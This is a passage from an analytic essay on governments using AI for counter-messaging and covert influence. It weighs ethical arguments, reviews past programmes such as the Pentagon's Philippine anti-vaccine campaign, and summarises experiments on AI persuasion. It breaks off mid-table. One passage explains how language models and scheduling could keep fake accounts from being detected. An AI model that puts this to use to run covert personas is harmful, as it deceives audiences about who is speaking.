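The argument is narrower than it seems, though. Someone has to verify that the statement is true, which is more work when a model invents details. The argument also concerns only who wrote the words, not whose name is on them. Most of Entorno Diario's articles were accurate, but it still misled its readers about who was paying.

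In war, the argument for AI messaging is that it can save lives. Persuading soldiers to surrender is better than attacking them, even if the message is deceptive. RAND's researchers had a similar idea when they suggested cloning an enemy commander's voice. But this argument assumes that the message replaces force, which must be shown in each case. The PRISONBREAK network posted its fake explosion while real bombs were falling on Evin Prison, so the message accompanied the force. An honest offer of safe passage might also produce surrenders, without teaching soldiers to doubt every later order, including an order to stop firing. Deception can increase the fighting too. A special operations leader has warned that AI-enabled deception raises the chances of a large conflict, as Tucker reported in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026).

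### What a democracy could lose

Lesser and McSween want more American messaging, but they warn that audiences who find it manipulative may turn against it, and that the United States could squander its credibility. This risk to credibility is the main practical argument against hidden messages. A democracy's statements are useful only if people believe them. Investigators expose some covert operations, and people who learn of one may discount the government's open, honest messages too.

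Covert campaigns can be exposed quickly. A marketing firm working for the Israeli government created the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake American think tank that published more than 100 unsigned reports in little more than a week. Orr Bueno (2026), in *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching*, describes it as an apparent attempt to influence search engines and AI assistants. Such a discovery gives readers some reason to question genuine institutes that hold similar views.

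Defenders of covert work can answer that exposure matters only if the audience hears about it. Across the network that included Entorno Diario, only one user had correctly named the American government as the funder. The defenders have a fair point about any single operation, but they assume that the office running it can predict which operations will stay hidden, and they count readers' ignorance as a benefit.

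Another objection is that deceiving people about a message's source wrongs them even if nobody ever finds out. People judge a claim partly by who makes it, and hiding or inventing the source prevents them from doing that properly. The philosopher Sissela Bok argued in *Lying* (1978) that deceit resembles violence because both can make people act against their will. On this view, a fake Filipino neighbour wrongs the person who trusts him even if his medical advice is sound.

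The difficult case is a reader under censorship. An Iranian who visits a website with a US government seal may be in danger, and her government may block the site anyway. These risks can justify withholding some information, such as who hosts a mirror of a banned newspaper. They don't justify inventing an Iranian author for the articles, because that deceives the reader about the source, whereas she can tell when a name has been withheld.

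The argument from norms is that democracies can credibly condemn fake accounts and forged videos only while they refrain from using them, and that other states will cite their example if they don't refrain. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, told The Intercept in 2024 that American use of fake online people would embolden other militaries to do the same. Russia and Iran already use such methods, but the norm also restrains allies, smaller states and private firms, though how much is unknown. The firms in Anthropic's cases included one in France and one in Turkey.

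Another objection is that a government that uses AI to answer hostile propaganda is likely to end up using it to answer honest critics too. The government decides what counts as hostile propaganda, critics often say the same things as foreign propagandists, and officials benefit when they can treat criticism as an attack. Republicans made a version of this argument against the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which they accused of helping to suppress conservative speech at home.

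Foreign propaganda can overlap with citizens' own views. In June 2026, OpenAI described accounts, probably from China, that posted comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI called the underlying debate legitimate, and many Americans have the same complaint for their own reasons. A government that rebutted the campaign would also be arguing with those Americans. The aim stated in the Special Operations Command document that Biddle obtained already went beyond rebuttal, to "suppress dissenting arguments" abroad.

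Anthropic found a commercial example in Malaysia. A platform that posed as a tool against disinformation managed about a thousand fake accounts and profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. One request was for a million artificial views for the sitting prime minister. The platform's operators sought a contract with the national communications regulator, apparently without success.

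Any public power can be abused, and a government could try to limit abuse of this one with a narrow definition and outside review. Attribution also helps. If a ministry openly calls its critics foreign agents, they can see the accusation and answer it, which they can't do when it comes from a thousand fake citizens.

### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that convincing fakes give dishonest people, who can dismiss genuine recordings as fake. One argument against governments releasing synthetic material is that the more they release, even for useful purposes, the more plausible such denials become. A democracy that documents war crimes with video has a lot to lose if genuine footage becomes easier to dismiss.

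Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested part of the argument in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, they presented real scandals involving politicians and varied how the politician responded. Some responses falsely called the story misinformation and stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more. Others used the same false claim to rally supporters against political opponents. Both types of response raised support for the politician across party lines and worked better than apologising or staying silent.

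The denials worked against written reports of a scandal but largely failed against video, and they did not reduce people's general trust in the media. This is somewhat reassuring, but the result for video may not last, because the participants had seen far less convincing AI video than exists now.

The experiments varied what a politician said about a story but not how much synthetic material people had seen beforehand, so they cannot show that one more official deepfake makes denial easier. A defender could fairly say that the internet already holds so many fakes that a few from a ministry would make no difference. But if a democratic government were caught forging a video, anyone who wanted to dismiss its genuine ones would have unusually good evidence. The government also cannot control where its fake ends up. CFR's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* recounts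 how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video of an American Senate candidate.

### Is it less wrong to deceive foreigners?

In *The Ethics of Countering Digital Propaganda* (2018), Corneliu Bjola, a scholar of digital diplomacy at Oxford, argues that a state may respond to propaganda attacks, but that how it responds affects its moral authority to do so. Retaliation is therefore a poor excuse for forging identities, because a government that uses them can no longer credibly object to them.

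Citizens give a democratic government its power and need accurate information to decide whether to take it back. A government that secretly persuades them interferes with the process that is supposed to control it. Deceiving foreigners does not do that particular damage, at least while the messages stay abroad, because foreigners don't vote in its elections.

Deceiving people abroad does less damage to democracy at home, because they don't vote there, but it is otherwise just as wrong. A woman in Manila deciding whether to be vaccinated has as much interest in knowing who is advising her as a woman in Ohio does. In one way she is worse off, because she can't vote out the officials who misled her and will find it harder to take them to court. If her country is a democracy, a foreign government that covertly shapes its debates is also interfering with her self-government, which is what Americans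 and Europeans complain of when Russia does it.

Deceiving some targets is easier to justify in war. An army may try to kill an enemy officer who is directing an attack, so it would be strange to forbid it from tricking him into retreating. This reasoning depends on his part in the fighting and doesn't extend to his neighbours or to a population whose government is hostile.

Some deceptions are objectionable even between soldiers. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant ruled out acts of war that would make trust in a future peace impossible. A faked ceasefire is plausibly such an act, because it gives the other side reason to ignore the next announcement and so makes a real ceasefire harder to arrange. A misleading radio message about where a battalion is heading does no comparable harm.

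Most influence work happens outside open war. Stradner and Lesser describe Russia, China and Iran as engaged in a long "information war" against the United States, which may be a reasonable description of the rivalry. As a moral argument, though, it would justify too much, because wartime permissions would become permanent in a conflict with no battlefield and no end date.

### Which arguments apply to which uses?

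Few of these arguments apply equally to all five kinds of use, and several depend on facts that argument alone can't settle.

| Argument | Kinds of use it mainly bears on | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals already use AI | Monitoring and translation for attributed messages; weak support for the rest | Whether greater output brings greater influence |
| Speed, languages and cost | Attributed messages and labelled chatbots | Whether AI-written messages persuade, and whether people see them |
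| Silence leaves one side | Attributed messages and labelled chatbots | Whether earlier counter-messaging worked |
| A true message stays true | Attributed messages; only the wording of other kinds | Reliable checking |
| Messages may replace force | Deepfakes and other deception aimed at combatants | Whether they prevent violence or accompany it |
| Exposure costs credibility | Lightly attributed sites, personas and deepfakes | How often operations come to light, and what happens next |
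| Audiences cannot weigh the source | Lightly attributed sites, personas and deepfakes | Mostly principle, plus whether readers notice small disclosures |
| Copying weakens the norm | Personas and deepfakes | Whether other states and firms respond to restraint |
| "Counter" will stretch | All five, and hidden uses most | Legal limits, oversight and spillover to citizens |
| The liar's dividend | Deepfakes and fabricated footage | Whether official fakes add to existing doubt |

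The objections about hidden sources mostly do not apply to the labelled chatbot, and the argument from truth supports it when its answers are accurate. But people who know they are talking to a machine that speaks for a government may still struggle to resist persuasion by a system that can answer every doubt for as long as the conversation lasts. If experiments show that such conversations change minds far more than a leaflet does, labelling may not be enough protection.

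## Did earlier counter-messaging programmes work?

Democracies have run counter-messaging programmes since the Cold War, but evidence that these changed what people believed or did is rare. Careful studies have mostly found small effects, mixed effects or none. The offices running the programmes nearly always know what they produced, and often know how many people, or at least how many screens, it reached. Many arguments for AI counter-messaging assume that the earlier programmes worked and that governments only need more of the same, sooner.

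### Open exposure and rebuttal

Perhaps the best-regarded American programme was the Active Measures Working Group, a part-time committee that officials from several agencies formed in the 1980s to counter Soviet disinformation. ("Active measures" was the Soviet term for influence work such as forgeries and planted news stories.) The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, describes the group's method as "Report-Analyze-Publicize", which meant collecting the stories, working out where they came from, and telling the public. Schoen and Lamb (2012), in *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications*, concluded that the group exposed some Soviet operations and made others more politically damaging to the Soviet Union.

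The clearest sign of success was the Soviet reaction to the group's 1987 report on the Soviet story that the US military had created the AIDS virus. Mikhail Gorbachev complained about the report to Secretary of State George Shultz that October, and prominent Soviet scientists disowned the story soon afterwards. Exposure therefore probably changed the Soviet government's behaviour, which is much easier to observe than a change in millions of readers. It is less clear whether it changed what readers believed, and the story continued to circulate after the Soviet Union collapsed. Gorbachev was also an unusually good target because he wanted better relations with Washington, which an exposed lie could damage.

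The State Department tried to counter Islamic State with "Think Again Turn Away", an English-language campaign on Twitter, Tumblr and YouTube. The digital outreach team of the Center for Strategic Counterterrorism Communications ran it, according to *The State Department Is Fighting With ISIL on Twitter* (Carroll, 2014). Staff sent retorts to well-known jihadists, posted memes and videos, and circulated images of Islamic State's brutality.

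Rita Katz, whose company monitors jihadists online, argued that these exchanges gave them "legitimacy and a stage", as National Review reported. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, thought it unclear whether the campaign was achieving its goal. It quoted a Western supporter of Islamic State who said the messages "will never change anybody", though he would have been unlikely to admit it if they did.

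Six marketing experts later reviewed the work for the government. According to The Washington Post, they questioned whether the government should run such a programme at all, and they particularly doubted messages that carried the State Department's seal. This weakens the case for relying on visible labels, because an honest label identifies the source, and the American government is close to the worst possible messenger for a young man already drawn to Islamic State.

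In 2016 the counterterrorism centre became the Global Engagement Center, and Congress soon added propaganda by foreign states to its task. The centre analysed foreign campaigns, paid outside groups to study and counter them, and published its findings. In November 2023, for example, it described a Russian-financed plan to pass articles to friendly editors in Latin America, who would publish them as local journalism. Such early exposure resembled the work of the 1980s committee.

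The centre's opponents were more concerned with speech in the United States. Newsday reported that conservatives often attacked it for calling out media reports it considered biased or untruthful. One grievance was a grant to the Global Disinformation Index, a British organisation that also rated American news sites and placed several conservative ones among the riskiest for advertisers. The State Department said its money had paid for work abroad. Two conservative outlets and the state of Texas sued in 2023.

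Congress did not extend the centre's mandate, and it shut down in December 2024 (KSL, *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*). Rubio closed its successor office on 16 April 2025. He accused the office of censoring Americans and said it cost more than $50 million a year, according to The Express Tribune (2025). Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the centre "an un-American assault on free speech" in the committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025). Senators rejected the censorship charge as a "baseless conspiracy theory" in a letter on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's website (2025). The dispute was mainly about Americans' speech and hardly touched on measured results abroad.

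The European Union's EUvsDisinfo faced a similar threat but survived. The EU's diplomatic service launched the site in 2015 after European leaders asked for a response to Russian disinformation. Its staff collect pro-Kremlin stories in a public database and attach a rebuttal to each. In 2018 it listed articles by Dutch outlets as disinformation, the outlets sued, and the site withdrew the entries. The lower house of the Dutch parliament then called for the site's abolition. The database contains thousands of cases, but that count only measures output. Any influence on the wider public would be very hard to trace because it would mostly pass through journalists and researchers, the site's natural users.

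Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, American and British officials tried to counter Russian propaganda before it appeared. They released intelligence about Russian troop movements and about alleged plans to install a friendly government in Kyiv and to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war. The *CGSR Disinformation Workshop Summary*, from the Center for Global Security Research at an American national laboratory, calls this prebunking successful.

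The US disclosures did not stop the Russian invasion. They may well have made it harder for Russia to convince people of a pretext, but nobody can know what would have happened without them, and the invasion itself was much of what persuaded people. When reporters asked for evidence of the planned video, the State Department's spokesman offered little beyond the declassified claim. If the Russian troops had gone home, the same statements would have looked like scaremongering. The officials gained credibility by taking a public risk and being right, which they could do only because they had good intelligence and superiors willing to release it.

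### Hidden and half-hidden work

Britain aimed some of its partly concealed messaging at its own citizens. In 2007 the Home Office, the interior ministry, set up the Research, Information and Communications Unit to counter terrorist propaganda. The unit relied heavily on a contractor that made films, websites and leaflets with Muslim community groups. The Guardian reported in 2016 that people working on one campaign, Help for Syria, had spoken to thousands of students and delivered leaflets to 760,000 homes without people realising the government was behind it.

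The leaflet figure measures only delivery. The community groups may have believed everything they published, but the report gave sceptics a reason to suspect other Muslim organisations of quietly receiving Home Office help, including any that had never taken its money.

US Central Command's WebOps programme used invented identities to argue online with people whom Islamic State might recruit. The Associated Press (AP) reported in 2017 that some of the specialists spoke poor Arabic. One confused the words for "authority" and "salad" and called the Palestinian Authority the "Palestinian salad". Workers also told the AP that people in the programme had manipulated data to make it look successful. If that is right, the programme's internal scores can't show whether it worked.

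Better figures exist for accounts that Twitter and Meta removed in summer 2022. *Unheard Voice* (2022), by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, analysed material from both companies on several covert campaigns in the Middle East and Central Asia over almost five years. The accounts promoted American interests and criticised Russia, China and Iran. Twitter listed the United States and Britain as the "presumptive countries of origin", but neither company named an agency.

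The tweets drew little response, averaging 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets each. Only 19 per cent of the covert accounts and pages had more than 1,000 followers. The two most-followed accounts in the Twitter data openly declared a connection to the US military.

The researchers also mapped the followers of the covert Twitter accounts and found that Iranians were the largest group. Among them, 2,429 belonged to communities that strongly supported their government and 2,415 to communities that strongly opposed it. Neither group is an obvious audience for persuasion. In the Central Asian campaign, two videos received hundreds of thousands of views on Facebook. One was about Kyrgyzstan's reported ban on Russian war symbols, and the other showed an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert. The farmer video had no political message, so its view count doesn't show whether the campaign influenced anybody.

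These numbers probably understate what a skilled covert operation can do, because they cover only accounts that the platforms found and removed, and the operators were clumsy. Many accounts posted in the first second of a minute, which people rarely do, and some Facebook pages appeared to have bought followers. The campaigns also used AI-generated faces as profile pictures, an early use of generative AI that did not help them attract an audience.

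The report affected the Pentagon more than the accounts seem to have affected their readers. Colin Kahl, then undersecretary of defence for policy, told military commands to account for their online psychological operations, according to The Hill's *Pentagon orders audit of clandestine information warfare*. Malay Mail (2022) reported that a Pentagon spokesman confirmed the review but cautioned against assuming that the department had run the accounts. DiResta, who helped write *Unheard Voice*, recalls that officials feared fake personas could damage American credibility even when the information was true.

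### The anti-vaccine campaign

The reviewers also examined the military's then-secret campaign in the Philippines, which disparaged Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine from spring 2020 to mid-2021. In *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), a Reuters investigation carried by Interaksyon, reporters identified at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation. Nearly all were created in the summer of 2020. A typical post said that the virus and the vaccine both came from China. In Central Asia and the Middle East, related accounts suggested to Muslims that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin. Sinovac said its vaccine had no pig-derived materials.

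The campaign began partly as a reply to Chinese propaganda, in which officials suggested without evidence that an American soldier had brought the virus to Wuhan. Commanders also worried that China was gaining influence in Southeast Asia through its medical aid. A senior officer told Reuters that they had not considered public health: "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud." At least six senior State Department officials argued in vain that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear.

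Reuters could not establish how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died because of them. The accounts had tens of thousands of followers between them. By June 2021, only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated, against a target of 70 million. That shortfall had other possible causes. Sinovac had become available only that March, a scare over a dengue vaccine in 2016 had already made many Filipinos wary, and disputes in the South China Sea had made them suspicious of China. The posts may have led to deaths, but it is also possible that they reached few people who weren't already hostile to the vaccine.

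That uncertainty doesn't excuse the people who ran the campaign, because they risked other people's health with no evident way of finding out what harm it did. Medical experts told Reuters that it could have weakened trust in vaccines generally, including the American ones that arrived later.

The military's own checks did not stop it either. Facebook's staff identified the fake accounts easily and warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020. The military promised to stop spreading COVID propaganda but carried on. Facebook then went to the new Biden administration, and the National Security Council ordered an end to all anti-vaccine messaging in spring 2021. Reuters found that some anti-vaccine posts appeared after the order was due to take effect, and that other deceptive COVID messages continued into the summer.

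An internal review followed in late 2021, and the Pentagon widened it after *Unheard Voice* appeared. A senior defence official told Reuters that commanders must now work closely with American diplomats in the target country, and that the rules restrict psychological operations aimed at whole populations. The auditors also faulted General Dynamics Information Technology, the main contractor, for "sloppy tradecraft", meaning it had not hidden the accounts' origin well enough. In February 2024 the company won a $493 million contract to continue providing clandestine influence services. Better concealment would address the auditors' complaint but would not help the Filipinos who read the posts.

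After the campaign was exposed, the United States admitted to the Philippine government that it had "made some missteps in our Covid related messaging". The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) reports this from a document that neither government has released. In public, a Pentagon spokesman acknowledged distributing social media content about Sinovac's safety, but said an initial review had found the military was not responsible for the posts Reuters had quoted. He would not say whether contractors were responsible. Senator Imee Marcos, who led a Philippine Senate inquiry, called the campaign "evil, wicked, dangerous, unethical".

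### What the systematic reviews found

Single programmes are hard to generalise from, so researchers have tried to pool the evidence. In *Measuring the Efficacy of Influence Operations Countermeasures*, Bateman, Hickok and colleagues (2021) concluded that fact-checking can reduce the harm from false information, and that relatively little is known about other measures. The evidence had barely improved three years later, when Bateman and Jackson (2024) wrote in *Countering Disinformation Effectively*, a guide for the Carnegie Endowment, that even the most-studied interventions are poorly understood and that progress will take decades.

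The most precise numbers come from research on extremism. A counter-narrative is a message that challenges the story an extremist group tells, for example by showing a member of a hated group who doesn't fit the stereotype. *Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* (Carthy, Doody and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 19 experimental studies for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social programmes. The review looked mainly at risk factors for radicalisation, such as hostility to another group or a belief that the group is dangerous.

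Across 11 randomised trials, counter-narratives lowered these risk factors by 0.38 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). If the scores follow a bell curve, this means the average person who saw a counter-narrative had a lower risk score than about 65 per cent of those who did not. Carthy and colleagues call that a small effect. The effect varied by technique, but most techniques were tested in few trials.

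| Technique | Trials | Change in risk factors (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples that contradict a stereotype | 6 | −0.40 | −0.70 to −0.11 |
| An alternative account of the same events | 3 | −0.39 | −0.53 to −0.26 |
| Inoculation: a warning plus counter-arguments in advance | 1 | −0.57 | −0.87 to −0.28 |
| Narrative persuasion | 1 | +0.08 | −0.39 to +0.55 |

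The inoculation result is encouraging for prebunking but comes from one trial. Seven studies without a randomised control group found almost no change, at −0.05. Most participants were students, and they saw the message because a researcher showed it to them. Evidence on the outcome governments care about most, the intention to act violently, was sparse and discouraging. The measures of that intention were also loose, and one study asked whether people supported American military action in Muslim countries.

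*A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns targeting terrorism* (Treacy, Reed and Glazzard, 2024) looked instead at campaigns in the field. The researchers searched nine databases and the websites of 62 organisations, and found 30 evaluations of 25 campaigns. Governments or the EU had funded at least twelve of them. None of the evaluations measured behaviour, and only three directly measured attitudes to extremism or extremist groups. Those three found either no significant difference or a mixture of improvement and harm.

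Treacy and colleagues rated 21 of the 30 evaluations as low quality and only one, a trial of a radio drama, as high. Listeners were slightly less inclined to justify violence, and 63.3 per cent were willing to work with the police, compared with 57.8 per cent in the comparison group. Their attitudes to extremism did not change. In 14 of the evaluations, the conclusions overstated the results or didn't match them. In one, tests before and after a video showed no significant difference, but the evaluators still called the video effective protection against recruitment.

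### Why results are hard to measure

Most of the campaigns in that review ran at least partly on social media, and most evaluators used the views, likes and shares that platforms count automatically. One set of videos against Islamic State got almost 1.7 million views, but on average viewers watched 8 per cent of a video. The campaign was meant for Sunni Muslims, but most of the comments came from Shia Muslims, whom Islamic State regards as enemies. Another project gained 22 Twitter followers, mostly people who worked in counter-extremism.

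It is hard to keep a comparison group away from the message on the open internet, because people share posts and the news covers the same events. Several of the better studies in the review could not rule out that the comparison group had come across the campaign too. Some also had no measurements from before the campaign, so the two groups may already have differed.

Rare outcomes make this worse. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would join a terrorist group, and that a campaign halves that number. Among a million people who see the campaign, five would join, compared with ten in a comparison group of the same size. With numbers this small, chance alone often produces a gap of four. To be confident of even an effect this large, an evaluator would need many millions of people and reliable records of who joined. Researchers therefore measure attitudes instead, and have to assume that attitudes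 predict violence.

Secrecy adds problems that statistics can't solve. A covert office can't openly ask its audience about the campaign. It usually can't publish its results, so nobody outside can check them, and the people who do see them often depend on the programme for their jobs or contracts.

Governments could still measure the effects of these programmes much better than they have. DiResta found that the Pentagon-linked site Al-Fassel bought separate Facebook advertising campaigns for Lebanon, Yemen and Egypt, and that a Russian-language sister site targeted individual Ukrainian regions. An office that can choose where its advertisements appear can also leave out some districts at random and pay an independent firm to survey both sets. For an open campaign this would be fairly cheap, and it would provide the comparison that most of these programmes lack.

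### Which failures could AI fix?

The obvious first uses for AI are language work and monitoring. A current model would not confuse "Palestinian Authority" with "Palestinian salad", and software could help the staff of a project like EUvsDisinfo find new stories in dozens of languages. It could also have helped them see sooner that a Dutch article was only reporting a claim, though a person would still need to check before the EU accused a newspaper of spreading disinformation. The Active Measures Working Group depended on collecting and comparing stories from many countries, which software now does well.

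Few of the failures happened because the programmes were too slow. "Think Again Turn Away" replied to jihadists on Twitter, where a reply takes seconds, and its critics thought it should not have replied at all. The disclosures about Ukraine came early because political leaders agreed to release secrets, and an AI model can't make that decision for them. In the Philippines, the military started quickly but took a long time to stop.

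AI is also a poor substitute for a credible messenger. In the evaluations that Treacy and colleagues reviewed, audiences mostly responded well to former extremists and their relatives, although some viewers called them weak or insincere. Unknown sponsors made people suspicious. "Say No to Terror", a campaign in the Middle East whose backers never identified themselves, inspired many parody videos. AI can subtitle a real defector's story or help him edit it. An AI-generated defector would be a covert persona, and his story would be worthless once viewers learned he wasn't real.

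Producing more counter-messages could even do some harm. According to one study in the review, platforms may lead viewers of counter-extremist videos to extremist ones, because the two share topics and keywords. Bateman and Jackson think good AI tools might help scale up measures against disinformation, but doubt that realistic, personalised content mainly drives people's beliefs. Very few campaigns have passed a field trial, and cheap production makes most sense for those that have.

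The operators' clumsiness, which the Pentagon's auditors complained about, is the failure AI could fix most completely. A language model can give 300 fake Filipino accounts different writing styles, and a scheduler can stop them from posting in the first second of every minute. With these tools, the accounts might have taken Facebook's staff much longer to find. The staff's warnings set off the series of complaints that ended the campaign, so the clumsiness did more to protect Filipinos than the military's own oversight did.

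## How well do AI-written messages persuade?

Evaluators of past campaigns seldom found out whether anyone had changed their mind, but researchers who study AI persuasion measure this. They ask people how far they agree with a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, have them read a message or chat with a model, and then ask again. A randomly chosen comparison group reads nothing or chats about something unrelated, and the difference between the groups is the effect. In text conversations of this kind, AI models now out-persuade champion debaters. But researchers pay participants for their time, whereas people who come across a ministry's message can scroll past it.

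### Articles and other fixed messages

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared AI-written articles with real covert propaganda, which they believed nobody had done before. They surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. The real articles came from covert campaigns likely linked to Iran or Russia. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote the others from a sentence or two stating a real article's main point, with three unrelated propaganda articles as style examples. One article claimed that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians.

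Among people who had not read a propaganda article, 24.4 per cent agreed with its main claim, compared with 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version and 47.4 per cent of those who read the original. When a fluent English speaker improved the instructions and picked the best of three outputs, agreement reached 52.7 per cent, higher than for the original.

The jumps were probably so large because few Americans had a firm view on, say, whether Saudi Arabia had promised money for the US border wall. The real propaganda was also a weak comparison, since only 38.7 per cent of its readers found it trustworthy. The researchers told participants afterwards that they had read propaganda, so the experiment can't show how long the effect would have lasted.

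Newer studies cover subjects on which people already have opinions. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people, in which AI-written messages shifted attitudes even on an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax. *Generative propaganda*, a study of the state-backed propaganda site DC Weekly, found that AI tools helped the site publish more articles on a wider range of topics. For fixed text, AI's clearest advantage is that it produces work of roughly human quality very cheaply.

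### Conversations

In a conversation, a model can respond to the particular reasons a person gives. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tried this with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words. They then spent about eight minutes discussing it with GPT-4 Turbo, knowing it was an AI. The model had instructions to talk them out of the theory.

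After people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI, their belief fell by 16.8 points more than the comparison group's in one study and by 12.3 points more in a second. In the first study, 27.4 per cent of those who talked to the AI about their theory ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, against 2.4 per cent of the comparison group. The conversations reduced belief in theories about the 2020 election and COVID-19. They also reduced belief among people who said the theory was extremely important to how they saw the world, though by less.

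Researchers have since tested what makes these conversations persuasive. *Just the facts* describes an experiment that varied the conversation in eight ways among 1,297 people, and the effect persisted under most of the changes. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended the method to some of the oldest conspiracy theories. These results are encouraging for counter-messaging, which often has to answer a false story, but every participant had first volunteered a belief and then stayed for the rebuttal.

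Elections are a harder test because many voters have already chosen a side. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published in Nature with the study, reports that the conversations raised support for the model's candidate by 2 to 3 points. That effect is small, but larger than the average effect of political advertising.

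Lin's team ran similar experiments with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reported that opposition supporters there moved by up to 10 points. Effects also reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Americans had been hearing about Trump for almost a decade and had probably thought much less about psychedelics. If that explains the difference, the shift of 2 to 3 points is a better guide to how far a foreign public might change its view of the United States.

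The largest set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average, were 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message when GPT-4o produced both, and 52 per cent more persuasive with GPT-4.5. By contrast, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British result deserves more weight because the sample was so large and the advantage appeared with two models. Even in that study, the written message had most of the persuasive effect of a conversation.

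### Models against experts

Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis that pooled seven studies and found this, although the results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the persuasion took place in a conversation.

Newer models have overtaken human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with competitive and professional persuaders between October 2025 and May 2026. The 6,923 people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

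The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. The models also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points. In a separate test, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for years. People who had talked to the AI gave almost 15 pence more, on average, than those who had talked to a canvasser.

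The researchers then made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, at about 50 words every 90 seconds. This eliminated the models' lead over debaters who had spent two sessions practising against the AI. Without the limit, the models wrote 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but with it they made only about 12. Their advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the amount of information they can produce at once, so a government arguing in short replies on X would probably gain little of it.

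### Persuasion and accuracy

The 2025 experiments also tested what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also made a small, freely downloadable model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o by using a second model to select the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. Both an office with a modest budget and its adversaries could do the same.

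Personalisation added little. Giving the model a participant's initial opinion, and in some versions details such as age and party, raised persuasion by 0.43 points on average. This weakens the claim that AI is useful for influence work because it can tailor a message to every reader, which is one of its main selling points. This kind of personalisation differs from answering an objection that someone has just raised, which the conspiracy conversations depended on.

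The model was most persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence. This instruction was 27 per cent more persuasive than simply asking the model to be as persuasive as possible, and it also worked better than storytelling or appeals to moral values. Carnegie's definition of counter-messaging, which favours stories and emotion over facts alone, may suit a short video better than a conversation.

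The most persuasive settings also tended to produce less accurate claims. Across all the 2025 experiments, 81 per cent of the models' claims were rated accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62 per cent when it was instructed to use facts and 78 per cent when it was given other instructions. Hackenburg's team estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would move people by 15.9 points. With those settings, the models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7 per cent of them were inaccurate.

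The chatbot made six or seven inaccurate claims in each conversation. If a foreign ministry ran 10,000 such conversations, its chatbot would make more than 60,000 inaccurate claims in the government's name, even if nobody had ordered it to lie.

The inaccurate claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell but it did not become significantly more persuasive. A government that insists on the truth may therefore lose very little persuasiveness. But it can't rely on the audience to catch mistakes. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones.

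A model can be more persuasive without being less accurate. Some models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. A ministry could restrict its chatbot to claims that staff have already checked. It would have fewer facts to use, but the models limited to about a dozen claims still matched well-prepared debaters. Staff would need to check most carefully where a model's knowledge is thin or one-sided. In Lin's experiments, models instructed to stay factual still made more inaccurate claims for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones.

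### How long the effect lasts

Most experiments measure opinions within minutes of the message. The few that contacted participants again give very different answers.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
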